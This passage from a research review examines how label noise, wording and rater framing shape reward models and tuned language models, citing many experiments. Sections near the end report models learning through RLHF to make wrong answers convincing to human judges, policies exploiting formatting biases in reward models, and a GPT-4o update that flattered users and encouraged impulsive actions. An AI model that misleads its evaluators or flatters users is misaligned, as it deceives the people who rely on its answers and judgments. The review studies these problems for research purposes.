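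Experiments roughly support this. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They describe accuracy as unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are reversed. With more labels reversed, the models' predicted probabilities moved toward 50%. On one dataset this made the probabilities more realistic, because the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

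"Unaffected" overstates how well the models held up, though. With 30% of labels reversed, they kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy. Guessing is right half the time, so a model with a best accuracy of 70% would keep about 71% of it just by guessing. The lowest result, 78.9%, came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on an Anthropic dataset of human preferences. If that model's best accuracy had been 70%, it would have fallen to about 55%, barely better than guessing.

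Wu used the same Anthropic dataset, with about 160,000 training pairs, and measured both accuracy and the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the average gap in a model with 86 million parameters, while it took 32.6% to halve it in a model with 2 billion. Accuracy changed little, falling in the smaller model by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

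Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more reversed labels. Shen and colleagues' results do not clearly support this. Their 7-billion-parameter base model lost the largest share of its accuracy on three of the four datasets, though it may also have started with higher accuracy.

The two papers agree on most of the facts, but Shen and colleagues interpret them as robustness, while Wu interprets them as damage that the usual test misses. The more optimistic reading would be right if every score gap had shrunk by the same proportion, but the rankings changed too. With 30% of labels reversed, Wu's smaller model preferred a different answer from the model trained without reversed labels on about 20% of test pairs. Accuracy fell by only 4.5 points because about 12% of pairs went from right to wrong and about 8% went from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between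 training runs.

Wu nearly eliminated the signal by reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs. The smaller model then disagreed with one trained on the original labels on 40% of test pairs, close to the 44% produced by reversing half of all labels at random, which leaves no information in them. Reversing the clearest 30% produced disagreement on 23%. This is a little surprising, since reversing those pairs might be expected to do more damage by teaching the model the opposite of the clearest preferences. The result held for both models Wu trained, but on a single dataset.

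Wu also tested how reward models trained on partly reversed labels affect a system's output. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest from up to 64 of them. The reward model trained on the original labels then graded the picks. Picking with a model trained on the original labels raised the grade by 0.335 points. The gain shrank as Wu reversed more labels, and at 50% the picks were no better than random ones.

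The result at 50% was inevitable because those labels contain no preferences to learn. The damaged models' own scores were also certain to rise with the number of answers, since the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the first, so a developer who monitors only those scores could miss the damage. The decline at lower levels of damage is more informative, but the grader was itself a reward model trained on the same data. The gains so measured show agreement with the undamaged model, and nobody checked whether people would have liked the answers less.

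Noisy labels may also push a reward model toward superficial cues such as length. In the main text, Wu writes that the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them reversed. But the first figure is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely scores follow a straight line as length increases, while the second is a Spearman correlation, which depends only on rank order. In Wu's appendix, the Pearson correlation rises from 0.16 to 0.29 as the share of reversed labels goes from zero to 30%, then drops to 0.15 at 50%. So reliance on length increased over the range that matters in practice, but by less than the main text suggests.

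With half the labels reversed at random, the data no longer favored long or short answers, but the Spearman figure shows that the model's ranking still followed length to some extent. That tendency must have come from the starting model or the training process rather than the raters' preferences.

### Why random reversals are a poor substitute for framing effects

These experiments may not show how much framing a reward model can tolerate, because they reverse labels at random. A random reversal is equally likely to hurt a warm answer or a cold one, whereas a wording effect may nearly always help the warm one. A wording effect that changes 10% of labels could therefore do harm even if accuracy survives when 30% are reversed at random.

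Suppose raters prefer an accurate but cold answer to a warm one 55% of the time, a lead of 0.2 in log-odds. Rewording the question put to raters then adds 0.5 to the warm answer's log-odds of winning. The accurate answer now wins only 43% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score it lower than the warm one. The new wording has changed about one label in eight, and that was enough to reverse the ranking. Reversing three in ten of the original labels at random would have left the accurate answer narrowly ahead.

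Random reversals pull all scores closer together, so a developer who tracks the average score gap would notice a problem. A consistent push toward warmth can instead widen the gap between warm and cold answers, and the reward model may look more confident.

Accuracy is even less helpful. Wu and Shen and colleagues damaged only the training labels and tested their models on unaltered ones, but a developer usually collects both sets on the same rating page. If the page leads raters to favor warm answers, the test labels will favor them too, and a reward model that has learned the bias will score higher for it. Bansal and colleagues' results fit this pattern, but Kern and colleagues' classifiers did no better when tested on labels from the layout they were trained on, perhaps because the layouts had little consistent effect on which tweets people marked.

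Random reversals are a fair model of misclicks, inattention and, if the software shuffles the answers, a preference for one side of the screen. The noise view predicts that a reward model will tolerate such errors, and it mostly does. The experiments don't test the other two views, because they include no shared influence and no rater whose preference depends on the question.

### The experiment that is missing

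No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to different framings of the same comparisons between language-model answers and then trained a reward model on each group's choices. Each experiment above lacks part of this design. Kern and colleagues and Balagopalan and colleagues trained classifiers, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a grid game, and Bansal and colleagues trained on an AI system's judgments.

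Two more recent projects each address part of this question. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in AI answers, people compared the same pairs of answers with and without a label marking the advertisement. The researchers randomized the order of the answers and used the results to evaluate AI judges, but did not train a reward model on each condition. *AIR* (2025) covers the training part. Its researchers changed one feature of a preference dataset at a time, including how the preference labels were made, and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on 30,000 pairs from each version. But the labels came from other language models, so the experiment cannot show how people respond to framing.

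Unlike Kern and colleagues' experiment, *LLMAdBench* also checked the reliability of its overall preferences, by repeatedly splitting the judgments from each condition into random halves and comparing the results. The reliability was 0.975 with the advertising label and 0.966 without it, so chance differences between raters could explain very little of any gap in overall preferences between the conditions.

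A developer could apply the same check to reward models without recruiting more raters. After collecting choices under two wordings, the developer would split each group's raters in half and train a reward model on each half. If models from the same wording disagreed on 15% of new pairs, and models from different wordings disagreed on 16%, the change in wording would have added little disagreement. The developer would still need to check whether models from one wording more often favored one kind of answer, such as the warmer one.

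## Which features of an answer's wording are learned as reward

The wording of an answer affects a reward model's scores most directly, because raters respond to it and it is part of the model's input.

### When a liking for certain wording is framing

If raters usually choose answers with lists, the reason may be that they like lists or that those answers are more complete. Only a preference for the list itself is a framing effect, so the test should compare two answers that say the same thing and differ in one feature of the wording.

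A correlation between length and reward does not always mean that padding an answer will raise its score. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models. In one of the strongest, longer answers to a varied set of prompts tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.27). But when a language model padded correct solutions to school math problems from about 170 words to about 480, the same reward model became more likely to score a wrong solution above the correct one.

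An older reward model in the test gave padded answers higher scores. Singhal and colleagues had reported in 2024 that longer answers tend to win in preference data, and the developers of several newer models chose their training data to remove this tendency. Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect, so that a short wrong answer scores higher than a long correct one.

When a reward model favors a feature of wording between two answers with the same content, the preference may have one of several causes. Raters may like the feature itself, or it may have accompanied something else they liked, so that the reward model learned an accidental correlation. The preference may also come from the pretrained language model that developers trained into the reward model. Few studies collect enough evidence to distinguish these causes.

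### Bold text and lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted formats in about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two models' answers. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones, and lists appeared in 38.8% of winning answers and 31.7% of losing ones. These figures imply that an answer won at least 63% of the time when it alone used bold text, and at least 55% of the time when it alone used lists.

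These answers differed in content as well as format, and better models may use more formatting. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to find recurring differences between paired answers, then estimated how each one related to winning after adjusting for length. On the same site, headings, lists and bold text were associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers, but better content could still explain part of the gap. They also note that a model can learn a feature even if it doesn't cause people's choices.

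Zhang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 and six other automated judges prefer formatted answers when the content is equal. They removed a format from answers that used it and had the judges compare the two versions, with 200 pairs for each format. The table shows how often four of the seven judges chose the formatted version, counting a tie as half a win.

| Judge | Bold text | Lists | Emojis |
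|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |

These percentages measure how consistently a judge favors a format, but not how strongly. If a reward model gave bold text an extra 0.01 points, the bold version would win every pair, but the effect on reinforcement learning would be tiny. Some effects must be larger, because Zhang and colleagues found cases where formatting led GPT-4 to choose the answer with worse content.

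No people judged these pairs, but *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared people with reward models on lists. It used a language model to write versions of the same answers with and without a list structure. Reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it at a similar rate. Raters' taste is therefore a likely source of the reward models' preference for lists, and people may have good reason for that taste if lists are easier to read.

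A reward model can also learn to prefer a format from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a dataset labeled by GPT-4, then added a few pairs in which the formatted version of an answer was always labeled better than the plain one. Without the added pairs, the reward model preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding list pairs equal to 0.14% of the dataset, or about 100 pairs at most, raised this to 71.5%. Adding bold-text pairs equal to 0.7% of the dataset raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

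This was an extreme case because the added pairs differed only in format, the same format always won, and nothing else in the dataset contradicted that pattern. In ordinary data, lists appear in losing answers too. But the result fits the earlier concern about features that are rare in the data.

Zhang and colleagues then used these reward models for training. A policy that already used a lot of bold text and lists used even more after direct preference optimization, regardless of which reward model labeled its answers. Training in rounds, with the reward model labeling new answers from the current policy each time, increased the formatting further. One round with 20,000 prompts had about the same effect as a single pass through 60,000, so repeating the process increased formatting more than adding data did. Each round also started from the latest policy, and the drift penalty was measured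 from there, so it excluded drift from earlier rounds. Zhang and colleagues also report that best-of-n exploits the same biases, and suggest that a policy can add formatting more easily than it can improve its content.

Deleting all the formatted pairs removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. A training method that separates formatting from quality worked better, reducing the win rates for bold text and lists from about 90% to between 50% and 53% with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. But a target of 50% is appropriate only if people are indifferent to formatting when the content is equal, and the human judgments in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* suggest that people are not indifferent to lists.

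### Padding, jargon and vagueness

Besides lists, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* covers length, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to strengthen it, then rewrote those versions to weaken it. Both answers in a pair are therefore rewrites, which keeps side effects of the rewriting from distorting the comparison. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and so did four reward models trained on the same data.

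The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half of the cases for jargon and vagueness. On average across the five features, the reward models tended to choose answers with more of a feature (correlation +0.36), while people slightly tended to choose answers with less (−0.12).

Part of this gap may come from the scoring. People could call a pair a tie, but the published formula counts a pair as a preference for the other version unless a majority chose the strengthened one. If people often saw no difference, they would appear to dislike the feature.

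Some of the pairs also fail the equal-content test. In the vagueness example, one answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while the other says that it "supports health". The second answer contains less information, so a reward model that prefers it has a worse problem than a framing effect. In the length example, the longer answer adds a recommendation to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day, which some readers would find useful.

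To find where these preferences came from, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer had a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4%. The researchers describe the labels as human choices, but the data combines several datasets from different sources, so these figures do not measure human raters' preferences alone.

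Jargon was slightly more common in the winning answers of the training data, but people liked it less when the rewrites isolated it from other differences, so its correlation with winning looks accidental. Perhaps the technical answers were often more expert in other ways. Lists showed the reverse pattern, with people liking them more when the rewrites isolated them.

The researchers conclude that reward models may turn subtle patterns in the data into much stronger preferences. Choice rates are weak evidence for this, because they count which version scores higher and ignore by how much. A win rate of 54.4% corresponds to a score difference of only about 0.2 points, but a reward model that had learned exactly this difference would still score the jargon version higher in nearly every equal-content pair. Testing whether the reward model had exaggerated people's preference would require converting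 its score differences into probabilities and comparing them with the share of people who chose each version. Choice rates are more relevant to best-of-n, where even a tiny score difference can decide which answer the developer keeps.

To correct this, the researchers added training pairs in which the chosen answer beat a version of the rejected answer rewritten to contain more of the unwanted feature. The rate at which the reward models disagreed with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, improving most for vagueness and jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not favored lists or flattery more than people did, so training them to penalize these features moved them further from human judgment.

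### Confidence, flattery and agreement

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports an early experiment in which generated answers varied in assertiveness. People preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their judgments of errors. The paper offers preliminary evidence that training on such preferences makes a model's answers more assertive.

A hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" changes an answer's wording, but it also tells readers how far to trust the answer. That makes it useful on a wrong answer and less so on a correct one. All of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with a hedge. When the hedge was added to correct answers instead, the models' accuracy in ranking them above wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average.

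Rater taste could explain some of this, but taste differs between groups. In Movva and colleagues' analysis, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a win rate 14 points lower in an Anthropic dataset, and definitive answers had a win rate 8 points higher on Reddit. In PRISM, where many conversations were about controversial subjects, answers that asserted definitive opinions instead of staying neutral had a win rate 8 points lower. Developers often combine datasets like these, which can give the reward model contradictory signals about how confident an answer should sound.

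In 2023, Anthropic found in existing preference data that raters tend to favor answers that agree with the user. In a more controlled test, Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The reward models then scored the user's wrong answer highest in 24% to 63% of cases. The answers had not changed, so the difference came from the framing of the prompt.

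Three of these reward models came from the same training process but started from different language models. Their rates of agreement with a wrong suggestion were 24%, 31% and 43%, which suggests that the starting model matters. The model with the 43% rate had 0.6 billion parameters and the other two had about 8 billion, so size may explain much of the difference.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested flattery without factual errors. People chose the more flattering version of an answer only about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. Commercial language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The raters in this test therefore showed no general preference for flattery, but a developer who replaced them with an AI judge could have introduced one.

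Some of these preferences are easier to remove than others. Fein and colleagues found a direction in the reward models' internal representations that corresponded to hedging, and removing it reduced the penalty for uncertainty. They could not use the same method to reduce agreement with mistaken users without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

### Statements of identity

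A few words at the start of an answer can change its score even if they have nothing to do with its quality. In their experiments for *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put sentences such as "I am a woman." and "I am a man." before existing answers, although the paper's abstract describes changes to the user's query.

One reward model was trained on a Reddit legal advice forum, with upvotes as the measure of preference. It preferred an answer with "I am a woman." added at the start to the original answer 98.8% of the time. Adding "I am a man." instead also beat the original, 93% of the time, so much of the effect seems to come from having a personal introduction. But the model preferred the woman's version to the man's 90.5% of the time, which an introduction alone cannot explain.

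Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the added sentence could outweigh differences in quality. The reward model normally picked the more upvoted answer 79% of the time. When only the less upvoted answer began with "I am a woman.", that fell to 61%, so the added sentence reversed many rankings but not most.

Kumar and colleagues then looked for the source of these biases by asking the underlying language models, before any preference training, which version was better. The models' preferences differed, but after training on the Reddit data they all favored "woman" over "man" and "Black" over the other racial labels. Reward models trained on Anthropic's data, where machines wrote the answers, generally scored answers without an introduction higher. The researchers conclude that these biases come mainly from the preference data.

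This does not mean Reddit users prefer advice from women. Nobody tested how people judge the altered answers, and the original comments rarely differed only in a statement of identity. Comments that mention being a woman may have received more upvotes for other reasons, such as relevant personal experience. When Kumar and colleagues added random identity statements to both answers throughout the training data, the reward model relied on such statements much less and lost little accuracy.

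*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that reward models also react to demographic information in the prompt, even in tasks where the answer should not depend on it. The paper reports that this partly explains why ordinary reinforcement learning makes the resulting bias worse.

### What the pretrained model contributes

Reward models trained on the same preferences can still differ if they were built on different language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma, two families of public language models. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma models' ten highest-scoring answers included, on average, five about relationships,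 such as "Love", and none about individual achievement or freedom. For the Llama models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3.

These public models also differed in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both families with the same data and settings. The gap between the two families narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In separate experiments that varied the amount of data, largely removing the gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

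This seems to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' finding that training made reward models converge. One possible explanation is that preference data replace the starting model's leanings only where the data contain relevant comparisons. Reddit comments often include personal introductions, but few preference pairs show whether people value love above freedom. If so, the starting model should matter most for features of wording that rarely differ between the two answers in a pair. The conflict may also arise because the two studies measured the starting models' leanings in different ways.

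In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, Christian, Kirk and colleagues report that reward models tended to give higher scores to more common English words. This pattern weakened for positive prompts, but not for negative ones, after adjusting for how positive the words were. They suspect that it comes from pretraining, where language models learn to give common words a higher probability. Raters may also contribute, given the preference for typical text described in *Verbalized Sampling*.

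### Gains and losses

Researchers have tested reward models much less on gain and loss wording. The direct test would compare a reward model's scores for answers like the earlier pair about surgery, where one gives the survival rate and the other gives the death rate. Movva and colleagues found that optimistic answers had a win rate 12 points higher in one dataset, but those answers also left out criticism, so their content differed too.

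The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues includes a looser test of framing. When they asked for the "best thing ever", the reward models' scores differed more between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones. When they asked for the "worst thing ever", the pattern reversed on average, though this was clear in only five of the ten models. They compare this to people who focus on a holiday's attractions when choosing one and on its drawbacks when deciding which to cancel. But "best" and "worst" call for different answers, so some of the change in scores is what a good reward model should produce.

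They also suggest that asking raters which answer is better, and never which is worse, may leave reward models poor at telling bad answers apart. This is plausible, but their experiment changed the prompts given to already trained reward models, not the question given to raters.

Language models that give advice respond to gain and loss wording. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) presented the same probabilities to seven models as gains and as losses, across 6,644 high-stakes decisions. The recommendation changed in 32% of cases, nearly always to or from "uncertain". When the wording switched from gains to losses, most of the changes were from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain". Reward models could have the same sensitivity, but these results do not show that they do.

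A test of gain and loss framing in reward models would also need ordinary paraphrases for comparison, because harmless rewording can change their scores too. *reWordBench* (2025) changes reward models' inputs in ways that should not affect how the answers rank. Even minor changes lowered accuracy substantially, sometimes to well below chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on one difficult set of chat questions, and also helped with other kinds of changes. If the paraphrases included gain and loss versions of the same facts, this training would presumably reduce the framing effect too.

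## What reaches the fine-tuned system

Users interact only with the policy, which is trained on the reward model's scores. A policy's answers can show framing effects that it did not learn from human preference data. It may have learned them from its pretraining text, or from the example answers it was trained on before any preference data was used. Many researchers have tested finished systems for these effects using experiments from psychology. Tracing the effects to preference labels is harder, because it requires models that differ only in those labels.

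### Framing effects in models' own answers

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 language models for 30 biases, using invented management decisions. Each test used two nearly identical prompts that differed in the element meant to cause the bias. The score is usually the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so a model that moves from 5 to 3 on a seven-point scale scores 0.4. Across 1,000 tests per model, the average framing score was 0.41 in the direction expected from people, while random answers scored 0.01.

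The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, scored 0.10 on framing. But it failed to choose an option in 33% of all tests, so its low score may reflect an inability to do the tests more than resistance to framing. Among the other models, Malberg and colleagues found no clear relationship between capability and overall bias. They did not give the same tests to people.

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models recommended inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Psychologists call this preference "omission bias". Dolan (2025) describes this study and three follow-ups in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

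The models also leaned toward answering "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person whose roommate has a serious problem during an important call. A model might answer "no" when asked whether the person should leave the call to help, and "no" again when asked whether they should stay on the call instead of helping. In dilemmas based on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the gap between "yes" and "no" answers averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models.

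In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. In Malberg and colleagues' management scenarios, however, models on average preferred change to the status quo, the opposite of the usual human bias.

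Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *OMIT the Action*, with two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one version of a dilemma about an injured deer, a friend will euthanize it only if you say so. In the other, the friend will do it unless you stop them. Answering "no" to both versions leads to opposite outcomes for the deer. Eight models answered "no" to both versions in 6% to 55% of the dilemmas. Larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the rate was 49% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 11% for one with 70 billion.

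These rates overstate how often the problem would arise in moral dilemmas generally, because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which a language model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. The average rate was about 30% on the selected dilemmas, but about 17% on a random sample of the full pool. "No" also always meant inaction in this test, so a tendency to say "no" would produce the same score as a preference for inaction. In their second study, Cheung and colleagues rewrote the dilemmas to examine both tendencies, and the models showed both.

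### Gains and losses in 2026

Sensitivity to gain and loss wording also remains large in some models. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models choices based on the disease problem, in which they could save a third of something for certain or gamble on saving all of it. The models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the wording mentioned losses, compared with a gap of 50 points among Tversky and Kahneman's students. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), a logically equivalent rewording raised the share of responses choosing one of two options from 4.3% to 68.8%.

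Chandramouli and Gernand also let the models read up to four short notes about the options before choosing. This reduced the gap in 17 of 18 cases, but the gap was reliably below 10 points in only two. Most of the notes gave reasons against gambling, so they may have pushed the models toward the safe option without making them less sensitive to wording.

Some of these results may occur because the models recognize a famous experiment. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, a 2026 study of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, the framing effect was close to zero when the prompt did not name the effect being tested. For two of Chandramouli and Gernand's models, most of the gap that remained after the models read the notes came from the scenario closest to the original disease problem, in which 400 people "will die for certain". A model trained on hundreds of summaries of that problem might reproduce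 its result without a general sensitivity to losses. The explicit mention of deaths could also explain the gap, and Chandramouli and Gernand tested neither explanation.

The results for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, depend on the task. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik compared 20 models in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) and found reasoning models largely insensitive to framing in risky choices. Chandramouli and Gernand cite this finding but tested no reasoning models themselves. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, however, gain and loss wording changed the recommendations of two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 33% of cases each. The rate was 63% for GPT-4o mini and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

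Differences in the answer options may explain some of this conflict. Nearly all the changes in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* were to or from "uncertain", and a test that forces a choice between two answers could miss them.

Models can show a larger framing gap than people even if training did not teach them a stronger bias. Suppose 60% of people choose the safe option under gain wording and 45% choose it under loss wording, and a model learns these percentages from their writing. If later training raises the model's probabilities to the third power, as in the earlier example of repeated jokes, it will choose the safe option 77% and 35% of the time. The gap grows from 15 points to 42, even if no rater judged an answer about gains and losses.

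### Before and after tuning

The most direct evidence that tuning matters comes from comparing a tuned model with its base model, which has been pretrained but not tuned. In *Instructed to Bias* (2024), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues found stronger cognitive biases in tuned models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, than in models without such tuning. The three biases they tested did not include gain and loss framing.

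*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, a follow-up by Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), includes a score for how much the believability of a conclusion affects a model's judgment of valid arguments. In T5, an older Google model, the score rose from −0.03 in the base model to 0.50 after tuning. But in OLMo, another model, it fell from 0.04 to −0.32, so tuning does not always push a model toward the human bias.

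Low bias scores in base models are also hard to interpret. The base versions of OLMo and T5 scored 28.6% and 23% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%. Models that struggle with multiple-choice questions may show no bias because their answers hardly depend on the question. By making them better at answering, tuning could then reveal a bias they had already absorbed from pretraining.

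Cheung and colleagues' fourth study partly addresses this problem by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. According to Dolan, the chat version showed strong biases toward inaction and "no", while the base version and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. So fine-tuning does not always produce these biases. But Centaur learned from human choices, and people showed little bias toward "no", so its answers may only reflect those choices.

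Maier told Dolan that the biases came from aligning the model with "what the company and its users considered good behavior for a chatbot". The study's comparison is good evidence that something in the chat training introduced or enlarged the biases. It is weak evidence that preference labels in particular were responsible, because Meta trained the chat version on both example answers and preferences, and the study did not separate their effects.

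Raters' judgments of answers could have produced the bias toward "no", although their own habits probably did not, since people barely had the bias. A rater who sees only the question about leaving the call might prefer a cautious "no", and another who sees only the question about staying might do the same. Each label is reasonable by itself, and nobody sees that the answers conflict. Ordinary preference data would not reveal the conflict, because each comparison concerns a single prompt.

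Preference data could similarly teach a model to respond to gain and loss framing, if raters preferred safe advice when the prompt mentions lives saved and riskier advice when it mentions lives lost. But probably few preference pairs involve such questions, so pretraining text seems a more likely source of this effect than of the bias toward "no".

### Swapping the tuning data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* tries to separate the base model's influence on biases from the tuning data's. Itzhak and colleagues took two base models, OLMo and T5, and two datasets of prompts with example answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They tuned each model on each dataset, with three random seeds per combination, and measured 32 biases. If biases come from the tuning data, models tuned on the same dataset should resemble each other, but if they come from pretraining, the resemblance should be between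 models with the same base.

The table shows the average framing score for each combination, with the range over the three runs in parentheses.

| Base model | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 0.52 (0.32 to 0.66) | 0.47 (0.36 to 0.58) |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.22) | 0.11 (−0.06 to 0.29) |

Switching the base model changed the average score by 0.36 to 0.39, while switching the dataset changed it by at most 0.05. The overall pattern of biases also followed the base model more than the dataset, though less clearly. Grouping the models by base scored 0.10 on a clustering measure that runs from −1 to 1, and grouping them by dataset scored 0.03. Both scores are low, so models with the same base still differed considerably.

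The training was lighter than usual, which may have helped the base model's influence survive. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and cut the Flan dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their version of Google's Flan-tuned T5 was a poor substitute for the original on framing bias, with an average score of 0.11 compared with the original's 0.44.

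Six models that other teams had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral also grouped by base model more than by dataset. LoRA is therefore unlikely to explain the general result, although the six models were not part of a controlled experiment.

The experiment is fairly strong evidence that, for the kind of tuning it tested, the base model matters more than the choice of example answers. "Pretraining" here has to include architecture, because OLMo and T5 differ in that too. The experiment also used only two datasets, and a dataset with many answers that favored safe options under gain wording might have had a larger effect.

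The experiment cannot rule out an effect of human preference labels, because it used Tulu-2 and Flan, which contain example answers but no choices between answers. Preference training can enlarge a small bias, so the same bias could have a larger effect in preference labels than in example answers. The amount of data may also matter, as Christian and colleagues found it did for reward models.

The same design could test preference labels directly. Researchers would collect choices about the same answers under two wordings of the rating question, then train the same two base models on each set. If the resulting policies grouped by wording rather than by base model, the labels would be the cause. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, trained on biased choices that they simulated rather than collected from raters.

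### Training on approval

Two cases come closer to showing the effect of human approval, though neither changes how developers framed the rating task. In the first, Wen and colleagues studied whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or solved a programming problem.

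After RLHF, people approved of more answers, but the models had not become better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems. If half of a model's answers are wrong, a 24-point rise in that rate increases its overall approval rate by 12 points without any improvement in correctness. Unlike in Wu's best-of-n experiment, people judged the answers, and the researchers knew which were right.

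Wen and colleagues then trained the model on a perfect reward, which it earned only when its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, people often said they were unsure, because the model had learned to pick the right answer without learning to explain it convincingly.

This is the best causal evidence among these cases because the researchers changed the reward and the answers became persuasive in a different way. It supports the claim that training on an imperfect reward can teach a policy to exploit people's weaknesses as judges. But besides being more accurate, the perfect reward gave the model no reason to write good explanations, which could account for some of the fall in approval. The experiment did not compare ways of collecting human judgments, so it cannot show that framing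 caused the original reward's flaws.

The other case involved ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI wrote that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

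OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI noted that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers, and believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

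Changing the weights on the signals can have this result even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a plain one, and the user signal scores it 0.5 above. The flattering answer then scores 0.1 lower overall if the user signal makes up a quarter of the total, and 0.1 higher if it makes up half. With the penalty weight of 0.1 used in earlier examples, a policy that started out flattering users 50% of the time would end up doing so 27% of the time when the user signal makes up a quarter, and 73% when it makes up half.

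OpenAI's explanation fits Shapira and colleagues' theory that training increases agreement when the reward favors it. The people pressing the buttons had also written the prompts, an arrangement that Schulman questioned. The explanation is only moderate causal evidence, although OpenAI had access to the training data and a reason to find the fault. The update also included newer data and changes to the use of memory, and OpenAI suspected that the combination was responsible. It did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the button signal.

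OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The user trial had the same weakness as Bansal and colleagues' matched tests, because it measured the model by the kind of approval that had helped to train it.

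## Which collection designs reduce the effects

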